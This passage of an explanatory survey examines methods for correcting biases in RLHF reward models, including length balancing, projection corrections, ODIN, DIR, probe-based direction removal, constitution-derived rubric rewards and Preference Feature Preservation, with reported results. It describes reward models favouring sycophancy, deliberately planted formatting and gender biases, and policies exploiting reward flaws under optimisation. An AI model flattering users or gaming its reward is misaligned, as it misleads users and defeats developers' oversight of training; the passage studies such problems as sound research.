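| Correlation between reward and length | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 62.2% | 59.1% |
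| Errors when annotators chose the longer answer | 19% | 44% |
| Errors when annotators chose the shorter answer | 64% | 37% |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 261 | 125 |

The policy's answers averaged 198 tokens before training on either reward, so balancing made them much shorter instead of just keeping them from growing. When GPT-4o compared the two trained policies, the one from the balanced data won 25% of the time, lost 45%, and tied the rest. Accuracy also fell with two other base models. It dropped from 60.7% to 54.2% on Stack Exchange data but hardly changed on a subset of HH-RLHF.

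Bu and colleagues conclude that treating length as a bias on every prompt removes a legitimate preference for detail on some prompts. The loss of accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the test labels come from the same annotators. If some annotators chose long answers for no good reason, the predictions of a reward model that ignores length should differ from their labels. The comparison between policies is more convincing, although GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers. The negative correlation and the higher error rate when the longer answer won also suggest that the correction went slightly too far.

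Balancing length also leaves correlated biases in place. For instance, if the remaining long answers win because they contain more lists, a reward model can still learn to prefer lists.

### Replacing people's choices

A flipped label records a preference that no annotator expressed. Chatbot Arena asked voters which response they preferred, and many evidently preferred the unsafe one. Flipping their votes replaces their judgement with the developer's, but the data still looks like human feedback. A developer who flipped labels on contested features, such as criticism of a government, could make it appear that the public wanted the model's politics.

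But training on the unaltered votes is also a choice. The developer has already decided whose votes to collect, on which prompts, and between which models. A developer who knows that the original Arena votes produce a reward model with 8.9% accuracy on safety, and uses them anyway, is responsible for the result. The votes also record only what people preferred in their own chats. Someone who prefers an explicit story there hasn't said that a public chatbot should write one for everybody.

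This reply justifies correcting the data, but not every correction. Flipping a label is easiest to defend when the developer can point to a standard outside the votes, such as a published policy on dangerous requests. There is no such standard for whether lists are better than prose. A developer can make flips easier to challenge by keeping the original votes and publishing the rule used to choose which pairs to flip.

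People could also correct what a model infers from their choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that shows participants short statements about what their choice seems to reveal, such as a liking for emotionally rich films. Participants can confirm, remove or change each statement, and the system uses these edits when it fits their preferences. In preregistered experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people), the edits improved predictions of choices the system hadn't seen. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles.

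This could catch cases where a reward model credits the wrong feature. The annotator who rejected the sustainable outfit could say they had nothing against sustainability and just wanted advice on formal wear. It wouldn't help when people mean what they choose, since an Arena voter who wanted the unsafe answer would presumably confirm it. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested predictions of each person's own choices and didn't train a chatbot on the edited preferences.

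## Correcting the reward

A developer can also leave the annotators' labels unchanged and correct the reward instead. One approach subtracts the contribution of a feature such as length from the score. Another builds the reward from named features, so the developer can see and change the weight of each one. Both approaches keep the record of what people preferred separate from the developer's decision about what to reward.

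### Subtracting what a feature adds

Let $f(y)$ be a response's score on the unwanted feature, and let $\hat w$ be an estimate of how strongly the reward model relies on it. The corrected reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat w\,f(y),\qquad \hat w=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The fraction is the slope from a regression of the reward on the feature. Subtracting $\hat w f$ from the reward is a projection that keeps only the part uncorrelated with the feature in the responses used for the estimate.

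Suppose the reward rises by 0.5 for every extra 100 words. A 300-word answer has a reward of 2.0 and a 100-word answer has 1.4. Subtracting the effect of length leaves 0.5 and 0.9, so the shorter answer now has the higher reward.

But the slope doesn't separate bias from quality. If longer answers really are better by 0.3 per 100 words, only 0.2 of the slope is bias. Subtracting 0.2 per 100 words would still leave the long answer ahead, 1.4 to 1.2. The full projection therefore treats every advantage of long answers as a mistake, the same problem Bu and colleagues found with balancing length in the labels.

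Some developers skip the estimate and choose a fixed penalty. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty of 0.001 per token during PPO training. When training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4%, and accuracy on school maths problems from 83.9% to 76.0%. With another starting model, average accuracy rose slightly. Reward models use different scales, so a penalty of 0.001 may be too large for one and too small for another.

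The estimate also depends on which responses are used. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high rewards, and quick factual questions get short answers with low rewards. Pooling all the answers would give a positive slope between length and reward, even if length had no effect on the reward among answers to the same question. Subtracting the length effect predicted by that slope would create a bias against long answers.

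Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with a length calibration published by Huang and colleagues in 2025. Across answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 (ignoring sign). Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose from 0.10 to about 0.12. The correlation within a prompt matters more for best-of-$N$ selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

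### Separating length from quality during training

A reward model can also learn the part to be subtracted. *ODIN* (2024) puts two output heads on one shared representation of the response. It trains one head to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, while training their sum to fit the annotators' choices. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other one. The length head corresponds to $\hat w f$ in the projection formula, but the model learns it together with the rest of the reward.

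*ODIN* compares methods by how high a policy scores at a given response length, because policies with similar scores can differ twofold in how much they write. The two-head design did better than the alternatives on this measure under both PPO and ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The best alternatives combined several adjustments, such as clipping the reward and penalising length, and the experiments gave no clear rule for tuning them together.

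Both *ODIN* and the projection formula remove a linear correlation with length, but a reward can depend on length without being linearly correlated with it. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 1 to 200-word answers and none to answers of 100 or 300 words. The correlation between length and bonus across these three lengths is zero, so neither method would detect a problem, but a policy would still learn to write 200 words regardless of the question.

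Li and colleagues try to remove dependence of any shape. Their method, DIR, uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero only if the two are independent. It trains the reward model to maximise

$$I(\hat c;\,x,y_1,y_2)-\lambda\,I(\hat c;\,b),$$

where $\hat c$ is the choice the reward model predicts, $b$ is the unwanted attribute and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The first term turns into the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second can't be computed exactly, so Li and colleagues replace it with an estimate from a small classifier.

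For length, the classifier uses the reward model's internal representations of the two responses to predict whether the chosen one is longer. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the representations so that its predictions carry less information. If the representations don't reveal which response is longer, a reward computed from them can't depend on which is longer. But the classifier learns only which response is longer, not by how much, and its estimate of how much the representations reveal is reliable only if it predicts about as well as possible.

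On RM-Bench, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. Most of the correlation remained, but some of it may be legitimate, since longer answers on the benchmark may often be better.

The effect on policies was clearer. With DIR, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.2% on the nine benchmarks after PPO, compared with 63.3% when Li and colleagues used a public Skywork reward model. Its answers to a set of difficult user questions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

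DIR also worked well against planted formatting biases. Li and colleagues added a few pairs in which a response won only because it had bold text or a list, following the design used by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%.

Their sycophancy test is harder to interpret. They added the words "Yes, you are right" to some training responses, then tested the reward models with the phrase attached to the worse response in each pair. A model that ignores the phrase should be equally accurate with and without it.

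| Training data | Ordinary model, without and with the phrase | DIR, without and with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in 80% of pairs, usually in the winner | 86.4%, 79.7% | 87.2%, 86.2% |
| Phrase in 40% of pairs, usually in the loser | 86.0%, 88.9% | 87.4%, 93.9% |

In the first row, DIR removed most of the reward model's preference for the phrase. In the second, the DIR model's accuracy rose by 6.5 points when the phrase marked the worse response, so it was still using the phrase, and more than the ordinary model did. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about sycophancy in general, because a fixed phrase is much easier to detect than agreement with a false belief.

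### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

ODIN and DIR both require training a reward model. Fein and colleagues correct one that already exists, using a few hundred examples. For length, they take maths questions and write a concise and a verbose version of the same correct solution. They record the reward model's last internal representation $h$ of each version, subtract the average for the concise ones from the average for the verbose ones, and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vector $p$, called a probe, points in the direction that stands for verbosity. They then remove that direction from every representation the reward model produces:

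$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=1$, nothing along $p$ remains. If the reward is a linear function $w^\top h$, as it is in most reward models, the corrected reward is

$$w^\top h'=r-\alpha\,(w^\top p)\,(p^\top h).$$

This has the same form as the projection formula, with $p^\top h$ as the amount of verbosity and $w^\top p$ as the model's reliance on it, but the estimate is made differently. Both versions of a solution are correct, so the probe is less likely to count correctness as length than a slope estimated from ordinary responses.

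The reliance can be positive or negative, so the same procedure can correct a model that rewards long answers and one that penalizes them. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
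| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa scored well on verbose correct answers only because it chose the longer text. After the correction removed this preference, it did no better than chance. The other models improved on verbose correct answers without losing accuracy on concise ones, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not significant.

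The correction for hedging worked even better. The four newer models had lost between 23 and 31 percentage points of accuracy when a correct answer opened with doubt, and the correction cut that loss to less than 2 points. Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred a direct answer to a hedged one on nearly every question in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After the correction, it preferred the direct answer more often when it had the question right (65% of the time) than when it had it wrong (34%).

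The strength $\alpha$ needs tuning for each model. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred level correlated with whether the answer was correct. At $\alpha=1$, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At $\alpha=1.5$, it was close to zero for both.

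Removing the length, hedging and position directions together did little harm elsewhere, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When reward models picked the best of 64 maths answers, the length correction raised accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. But nobody trained a policy with reinforcement learning on the corrected rewards, so these results don't show whether the corrections would still work under stronger optimisation.

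### Why the same method fails on agreement

Fein and colleagues also built a probe for agreement by comparing answers that accepted a user's suggestion with answers that rejected it. They reran their earlier test of how often a reward model yields to a wrong suggestion, and measured how often it followed a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong.

| Reward model and benchmark | Yields to a wrong user | Follows a right user |
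|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, MMLU | 34.6% → 35.9% | 35.5% → 37.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K-MC | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first row, the correction made Skywork-Qwen-8B much less likely to accept incorrect suggestions, but also much less likely to accept correct ones (last column). On GSM8K-MC, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, it made AllenAI-Llama-8B worse in both respects. Fein and colleagues call these effects inconsistent and don't explain why yielding increased in that case.

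The loss of helpful agreement is easier to explain. The probe represents agreement in general, and the reward models don't seem to separate justified from unjustified agreement. When Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' representations to distinguish the two, it scored an AUC between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. A similar classifier for length scored at least 0.996 on the four newer models. Subtraction only suits features that are bad wherever they occur, and agreement is sometimes justified.

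### Building a reward from a constitution

Many of these difficulties come from having to find a feature inside a model that wasn't designed to show it. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the reward a weighted sum of separately scored behaviours. Go and colleagues did this earlier with 13 attributes, and SARM does it with features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Gaebler and colleagues start from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long public document about how the model should behave, and divide it into 329 rubric items.

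Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, a source passage and notes for the grader. Any item that mixed two behaviours was split during repeated rounds of grading and revision. For example, a single scale for political balance can't distinguish a response that argues both sides from one that argues neither, so the rubric scores left-leaning and right-leaning arguments separately. It also scores harsh and soft feedback separately, so that a higher score always means more of one behaviour.

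Many items almost never apply to a given set of prompts, and, as with measurable preferences, rankings can't reveal the weight of an item that doesn't vary. Gaebler and colleagues therefore kept the items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies 10% of the time, and added the items they planned to adjust, for a total of 89.

To set the weights, a language model read the constitution and picked the best of several responses, then the best of the rest, until it had ranked them all. The researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. At each step, the probability of picking response $y$ from the remaining set $S$ is

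$$\frac{e^{\beta^\top\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'\in S}e^{\beta^\top\phi(x,y')}},$$

where $\phi$ is the list of 89 scores and $\beta$ holds their weights (it has nothing to do with the KL penalty). With two responses left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, with each model grading and ranking the responses used to train it.

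They could then change a weight by hand, select the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and fine-tune the model on the selected responses. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made all three models more conservative, including on topics that weren't in the training data. It had little effect on how harmful their answers were.

Giving each behaviour its own weight didn't fully separate them, so a developer who changes one may also affect others. Rewarding helpfulness also shifted some models in a liberal direction, and it made answers to unsafe requests more harmful as well as more helpful.

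### A positive weight on sycophancy

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but when Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. In an ordinary reward model, the same incentive would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

The measurement behind this weight avoids much of the trouble with Fein and colleagues' probe. An early version of the rubric item looked for praise, but praise can be deserved. In the final version, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response from the same model, and checks whether the two responses reach different judgements. A second item measures movement away from what the user wants to hear, because a model could otherwise avoid the penalty by contradicting people.

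Suppose a user says they love a poem, and the candidate responses rate it from 1 to 5. If the model rates the poem 3 when it doesn't know the user's opinion, ratings of 4 and 5 count as sycophantic, and ratings of 1 and 2 count as false independence. With a large enough penalty on both, the response that rates the poem 3 gets the highest reward, whether the user says they love the poem or hate it.

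Gaebler and colleagues tested the penalty by asking models to rate the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The models had trained on feedback about poems and maths solutions, but the gap also narrowed for written arguments.

Some of the gap remained even when the penalty outranked everything else in the reward. One cause is grading error, since a sycophantic response wins if the grader wrongly scores it low on sycophancy. The test also doesn't show whether a model still changes its answer when a user gives a good reason, which is the kind of agreement that Fein and colleagues' correction removed.

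Because a developer might not want to inspect 89 weights one by one, Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with *sign constraints*, in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine the size of each weight. The researchers left the two political items unconstrained, and the results were similar.

A sign constraint would stop Gemma's reward from favouring sycophancy but might not penalise it, because the weight could be zero. The preference could also reappear in another weight. If sycophantic responses tend to be warm, for instance, the weight on warmth may rise to compensate. Someone also has to decide the right sign for each item in advance, which is hard for a behaviour such as asking a clarifying question, whose value depends on the prompt.

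### How leaving a feature out can protect

Sign constraints and penalties only work on behaviours that the rubric measures. Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a rubric can block a bias that it can't express. They asked models to choose between two jobs for a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, and varied only the person's name and pronouns.

They then added a bias to the preference labels. Whenever the preferred response went against the gender stereotype, they flipped the label with probability $q$, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1. The share of preferred recommendations that matched the stereotype was between 52% and 58% at $q=0$, depending on the model, and 100% at $q=1$. They trained rubric rewards and five ordinary neural reward models on these labels, and used each to select responses for fine-tuning.

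When neural reward models selected the responses, the trained models made many more stereotyped recommendations as $q$ rose. They also became more likely to recommend films according to gender, although the planted bias concerned only jobs. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little. Sign constraints on the weights made no real difference, so the protection seems to come from the rubric items themselves.

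The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but it measures only the size of the difference, not whom it favours. Suppose two people called Ashley and David have identical descriptions, and the model recommends teaching in a preschool when it doesn't know the name. Recommending an electrician's job to either of them then counts as different treatment. The biased labels favour the preschool job for Ashley, which pushes the weight on different treatment down, and the electrician's job for David, which pushes it up. The two effects cancel, and no value of the weight could reproduce the stereotype for both people.

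A neural reward model receives the name and the job together, so it can learn the pattern directly. The rubric leaves that combination out, but it could still learn part of the pattern if its other items predict it well. In the earlier example about bullet points, the regression left out length and attributed its effect to bullets. Similarly, if stereotyped recommendations happened to sound more caring, the weight on care would absorb part of the bias.

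Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, apply the same idea to decisions such as hiring and university admissions, where the available labels are past human evaluations. They replace a standard embedding of each application with scores on criteria chosen by experts. If past evaluators favoured applicants from certain backgrounds, a standard embedding may contain enough clues about background for a model to reproduce that preference, while scores on relevant criteria contain fewer. They report that models trained on these scores reduced disparities between groups and improved measures of the selected cohort's quality. They also give theoretical support for the method under conditions they consider plausible.

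The comparison with neural reward models was slightly uneven because the training data differed. Gaebler and colleagues trained the neural models on 400 hiring pairs, all subject to the planted bias. They fitted the rubric weights to 200 of those pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from the experiments on politics, harm and sycophancy. Some of the rubric's stability may therefore come from the unaltered rankings. Fitting the weights to the hiring pairs alone would show how much.

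### AI rankings, fixed candidates and grading errors

No human annotators ranked the responses in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments. The positive sycophancy weight reflects Gemma's judgements, and the researchers added the gender bias deliberately. The method could use human rankings just as easily, but human biases may be spread across several features. For example, annotators who like flattery might show it through the weights on warmth, encouragement and tact as well as sycophancy, so a developer who corrected only the sycophancy weight would miss much of the bias.

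The models also learned from responses that existed before training began. For each prompt, the reward only had to pick the best of a few candidates, including deliberate variations such as a refusal or a softened answer. Reinforcement learning is a much harder test of a reward, because the policy keeps writing new responses and can find ones that score well for the wrong reasons. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't settle whether a rubric would hold up under reinforcement learning. They add that optimization pressure could shift to a behaviour missing from the rubric, so leaving a behaviour out to block a planted bias can also leave a developer unable to correct a new one.

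Every score depends on a language model applying the rubric correctly, and Gemma alone produced roughly 2.35 million item grades. Random errors mostly weaken a correction, as they did for sycophancy. Systematic errors are more dangerous, such as mistaking confidence for accuracy, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. Each model graded the responses selected for its own training, so the model trained from it could also learn flaws that the grader failed to notice.

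## Conditioning generation on preference features during online training

In online preference learning, a model writes the responses it will later learn from, so a developer can also intervene before the responses are labeled. With Preference Feature Preservation (PFP), a method proposed by Kim and colleagues, the developer tells the model which features each response should have, aiming to keep the mix of features close to that of the original preference data however many rounds of training follow.

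### Writing attributes into the prompt

Developers were putting response attributes into prompts before PFP. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained a model to predict seven human ratings of a response, including quality, toxicity and humour, on a scale from 0 to 9. They used this model to rate the responses in other datasets, then fine-tuned a language model on prompts that included the ratings. They then had the language model write new responses at the highest quality setting, rated those the same way, and fine-tuned it again.

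Users can choose the finished model's settings. When Dong and colleagues asked for a good way to spend a day, the model listed activities at low humour settings, but at the highest it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" The toxicity setting had a more modest effect. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, raising it from 0 to 9 increased the average score on an automatic toxicity detector from 0.063 to 0.104.

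Conditioning generation on a rating doesn't remove the rating's bias. Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 for their main evaluation, and their larger model wrote answers averaging 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. The two models differ in many ways, so these settings may not be the cause of the extra length. But if raters gave longer responses higher marks for quality, asking the model for top quality also means asking for a longer response.

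The model may also fail to follow the settings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original SteerLM doesn't explicitly enforce them. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses to each prompt and trains the model towards $P(y \mid a,x)$, the distribution of responses $y$ given a prompt $x$ and attributes $a$. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to $P(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x,y)$, and a reward model supplies the second factor. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its modified version of SteerLM moved far from the fine-tuned starting model and had a very high perplexity. *Steerable by Design* (2026) moved conditioning into pretraining and used a SteerLM-style model as a baseline.

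SteerLM leaves the choice of settings to the user. PFP chooses them for every training prompt, using features that it infers from preference labels.

### Inferring features, then predicting them

PFP describes each preference along five dimensions with five options each. Kim and colleagues adapted the list from *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), which introduced Janus, a model trained to follow system messages describing what a user wants.

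| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Style | Clarity, conciseness, format, vividness, consistency |
| Tone | Formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging, familiar |
| Harmlessness | Sensitivity, safety, accuracy, morality, trustworthiness |
| User's background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert |
| Informativeness | Relevance, practicality, depth, creativity, efficiency |

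For each labelled pair, GPT-4o reads the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. For each dimension, it then picks the option the annotator probably preferred. For the outfit record, it might pick clarity, sophisticated, trustworthiness, novice and practicality.

GPT-4o has to pick an option in every dimension, even if tone, for example, didn't affect which response was preferred. No option covers flattery, padding or false confidence, so GPT-4o may record a vote for a padded answer as a preference for depth. PFP also doesn't test the inferred reasons on other pairs, a step that proved essential in Inverse Constitutional AI.

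A new prompt has no responses to compare yet, so PFP must predict the features from the prompt alone. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier of about 300 million parameters for each dimension. On 917 held-out examples, the classifiers matched GPT-4o's labels 50% to 54% of the time on four dimensions and 69% of the time on informativeness.

GPT-4o chose depth in 65.5% of the seed pairs, so a classifier that ignored the prompt and always answered "depth" would do nearly as well as the one for informativeness. Random guessing among the five options is too easy a comparison, since it would match only 20% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did worse in all five dimensions and scored 62% on informativeness. Kim and colleagues blame the small training set and the rarity of some options. Another possible reason is that you often can't tell from a prompt what its author wants. Someone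 who asks about cactus soil, for example, could be happy with one sentence or a page.

The classifiers also over-predicted the common options. Depth made up 82.0% of the predictions for informativeness, well above its share in the seed data. Using these predictions directly would introduce a skew into PFP.

### Restoring the proportions

PFP therefore adjusts the predictions until their averages match the seed data. Let $q(x)_j$ be the classifier's probability for option $j$ on prompt $x$, and let $P_j$ be the option's share among the seed pairs. The adjusted probabilities $\tilde q(x)_j$ should stay close to $q(x)_j$, sum to 1 over the options for each prompt, and average to $P_j$ across all prompts.

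Kim and colleagues use the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which alternates between two simple corrections. It rescales each option so that its average is right, which spoils the totals for individual prompts, and then rescales each prompt so that its probabilities add up to 1, which slightly spoils the averages. The errors shrink with each pass. When the algorithm starts from the classifier's probabilities, the result has the form

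$$\tilde q(x)_j=\frac{c_j\,q(x)_j}{\sum_k c_k\,q(x)_k},$$

with one multiplier $c_j$ per option, shared by all prompts.

With two options, this is the same as multiplying the odds of one by a single number. Suppose depth and brevity are the only options, the seed data are split evenly between them, and the classifier gives depth the following probabilities on four new prompts.

| Prompt | Predicted probability of depth | Odds | Odds × 0.30 | Adjusted probability |
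|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 9.00 | 2.70 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.75 | | | 0.50 |

The first pass multiplies the probabilities of depth by 0.50/0.75 and those of brevity by 0.50/0.25. Rescaling each prompt's probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.33 for depth, which average 0.52. A second pass brings them within half a percentage point of the final values. PFP then draws a feature at random using the adjusted probabilities, so prompt A would get depth 73% of the time.

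Scaling keeps the classifier's ranking of the prompts. The odds for A are six times the odds for D both before and after scaling. If the classifier is wrong about which prompts call for depth, depth will be requested equally often overall, but for the wrong prompts.

In the real data, scaling lowered the share of depth from 82.0% to 61.4% and of formatting from 44.5% to 34.7%. It raised the share of "novice", an uncommon option, from 7.2% to 12.1%. These shares are much closer to the target seed shares of 65.5%, 36.2% and 10.7%, but all three slightly overshot. The four-point gap for depth is too large to be sampling noise if the figures cover several thousand prompts.

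Matching the seed data's mix of features makes sense only if that mix also suits the new prompts. It probably did in the main experiment, because the seed data and the new prompts both came from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. A developer who moved from general questions to medical ones would have less reason to want 36% of responses to emphasise formatting.

### From features to a training pair

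Next, GPT-4o turns a prompt's five features into a system prompt, a paragraph of instructions that precedes the user's question. For example, the features "format, formal, accuracy, basic, depth" became an instruction to act as a formal, precise expert who gives detailed, well-structured answers to someone with basic knowledge.

At first, both responses to a question used the same system prompt, which made them too similar for useful comparisons. PFP therefore has GPT-4o write two system prompts from the same features, and the policy writes one response with each. In the first round, GPT-4o uses a sampling temperature of 1.25, which makes the prompts' wording quite varied. The temperature falls by 0.25 each round, and Kim and colleagues expect the responses to become more alike and gradually harder to compare.

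To label the pairs, PFP uses SPA. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, introduced this method to stretch a small set of labels over many new prompts, and three of the four researchers later worked on PFP. Given a system prompt $s$, the policy's implicit reward favours $y_1$ over $y_2$ if

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid s,x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_1 \mid s,x)}>\log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid s,x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2 \mid s,x)}.$$

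The winner is the response whose probability has risen more so far in training. PFP picks one of the two system prompts at random for this comparison. The rest of the round is ordinary DPO training.

This procedure should reduce drift for two reasons. First, the less common features keep appearing in the training responses because PFP keeps requesting them. Second, when both responses to a prompt are generated with the same targets for tone and depth, they should differ less in these features, so the label is less likely to reward one tone over another.

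### Shorter answers and a slightly higher win rate

Kim and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on the 10,000 seed pairs, then ran the four rounds of 5,000 prompts. The UltraFeedback labels come from GPT-4's ratings, although they describe them as human preferences. They compared PFP with ordinary SPA and with Iterative DPO, which used PairRM as its reward model.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with GPT-4's own. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to remove the advantage of longer answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers out of 10 on tasks such as writing, maths and role-play.

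| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 7.58% | 901 | 6.34 |
| DPO on seed pairs, no system prompts | 9.93% | 1,409 | 6.34 |
| DPO on seed pairs, with system prompts | 9.27% | 1,135 | 6.61 |
| Iterative DPO | 13.13% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| SPA | 14.23% | 2,412 | 6.56 |
| PFP | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

PFP differs most from the other methods in answer length. Over the four rounds, SPA made answers 71% longer than those of its initial DPO model, and Iterative DPO made them 21% longer. PFP's answers grew by only 5%.

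In response to a test question about what type of soil suits a cactus, the model trained with Iterative DPO wrote five numbered points and a summary, while the PFP model wrote a single paragraph. Most people would probably find the paragraph easier to read, although it left out the proportions for mixing the soil.

The comparison with Iterative DPO isn't entirely fair. Kim and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for Iterative DPO and 0.1 for SPA and PFP, so Iterative DPO was penalized less for drifting from its reference model. SPA is the better baseline because it used the same $\beta$ and labelling method as PFP.

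PFP's lead over SPA in win rate is small and might be due to chance. The table shows each method's best run out of three. Across all three runs, PFP averaged 14.61% and SPA 13.15%. Kim and colleagues say the low variance supports the statistical significance of the difference, but a t-test on the six results gives a p-value of about 0.1.

All of these runs also began with the same initial DPO model, so they don't show how much the choice of seed pairs matters. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, SPA's win rate ranged from 13.77% to 16.38% across three random sets of seed pairs. The original SPA reached 15.39% after three rounds, about the same as PFP. That version used fewer labels (2,000), many more unlabelled prompts (58,000), and a step for handling doubtful labels that Kim and colleagues left out of their comparison.

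Two further experiments in the appendix tested whether the results generalise. With Llama-3-8B, PFP raised the win rate from 10.12% for ordinary DPO to 15.05%, while the average response length rose only from 1,046 to 1,082 characters. But the experiment didn't include SPA or Iterative DPO, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from conditioning rather than from four more rounds of training. With new prompts from another dataset, OpenHermesPreferences, PFP's win rate after two rounds was only slightly higher than SPA's (12.51% against 12.17%), and its MT-Bench score was lower (6.68 against 6.78).

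Kim and colleagues published PFP in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2025. There doesn't appear to be an independent replication yet.

### Do the feature labels matter?

Kim and colleagues changed or removed parts of PFP to find out what each contributes.

| Version of PFP | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.24% | 1,187 | 6.88 |
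| Features picked at random | 11.58% | 1,211 | 6.76 |
| Classifier without scaling | 12.52% | 1,226 | 6.45 |
| One system prompt per pair | 10.79% | 1,276 | 6.69 |
| Two system prompts, constant temperature | 12.30% | 1,217 | 6.56 |
| Temperature rising instead of falling | 11.64% | – | 6.63 |
| More scaling steps (10,000 instead of 100) | 12.25% | – | 6.81 |

Random features produced answers of almost the same length as the full method did, so the short answers don't depend on correct feature labels. They seem to come from training with varied system prompts, regardless of the prompts' content. Results from the initial DPO model support this, since adding system prompts had already cut its answers from 1,409 characters to 1,135 before any online training.

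Correct labels seem to help the win rate, which rose from 11.58% to 15.24%. But every altered version did worse than SPA and Iterative DPO, even those with small changes such as a constant temperature. The drops are larger than the variation between PFP's three runs, so they are probably not just noise. If the method beats its baselines only with one combination of settings, some of its lead may come from the search for that combination.

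The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the idea that preserving the distribution causes the improvement. Running the scaling for longer should match the seed proportions more closely, yet it lowered the win rate by three points. Kim and colleagues say that longer scaling forces the predictions towards the overall distribution and loses information about each prompt. They may be right, but then a closer match isn't always better, and a developer would have no obvious way to know when to stop scaling.

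Kim and colleagues also compared PFP with two direct corrections for length applied to Iterative DPO. One was a fixed length penalty on the reward, and the other was R-DPO, which adds a length term to the DPO loss. The penalty reduced the average length from 1,709 characters to 1,689, and R-DPO reduced it to 1,613, while PFP reduced it far more.

This was a weak test of the corrections. Kim and colleagues chose the correction strengths after the first round, when Iterative DPO had added only 9 characters to the initial model's average answer, so there was little excess length to correct. They picked a penalty that gave an average of 1,406 characters over one that gave 1,414. A more informative experiment would add a length penalty to SPA, whose answers grew by 1,000 characters, and tune it over all four rounds.

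### Honesty and harmlessness

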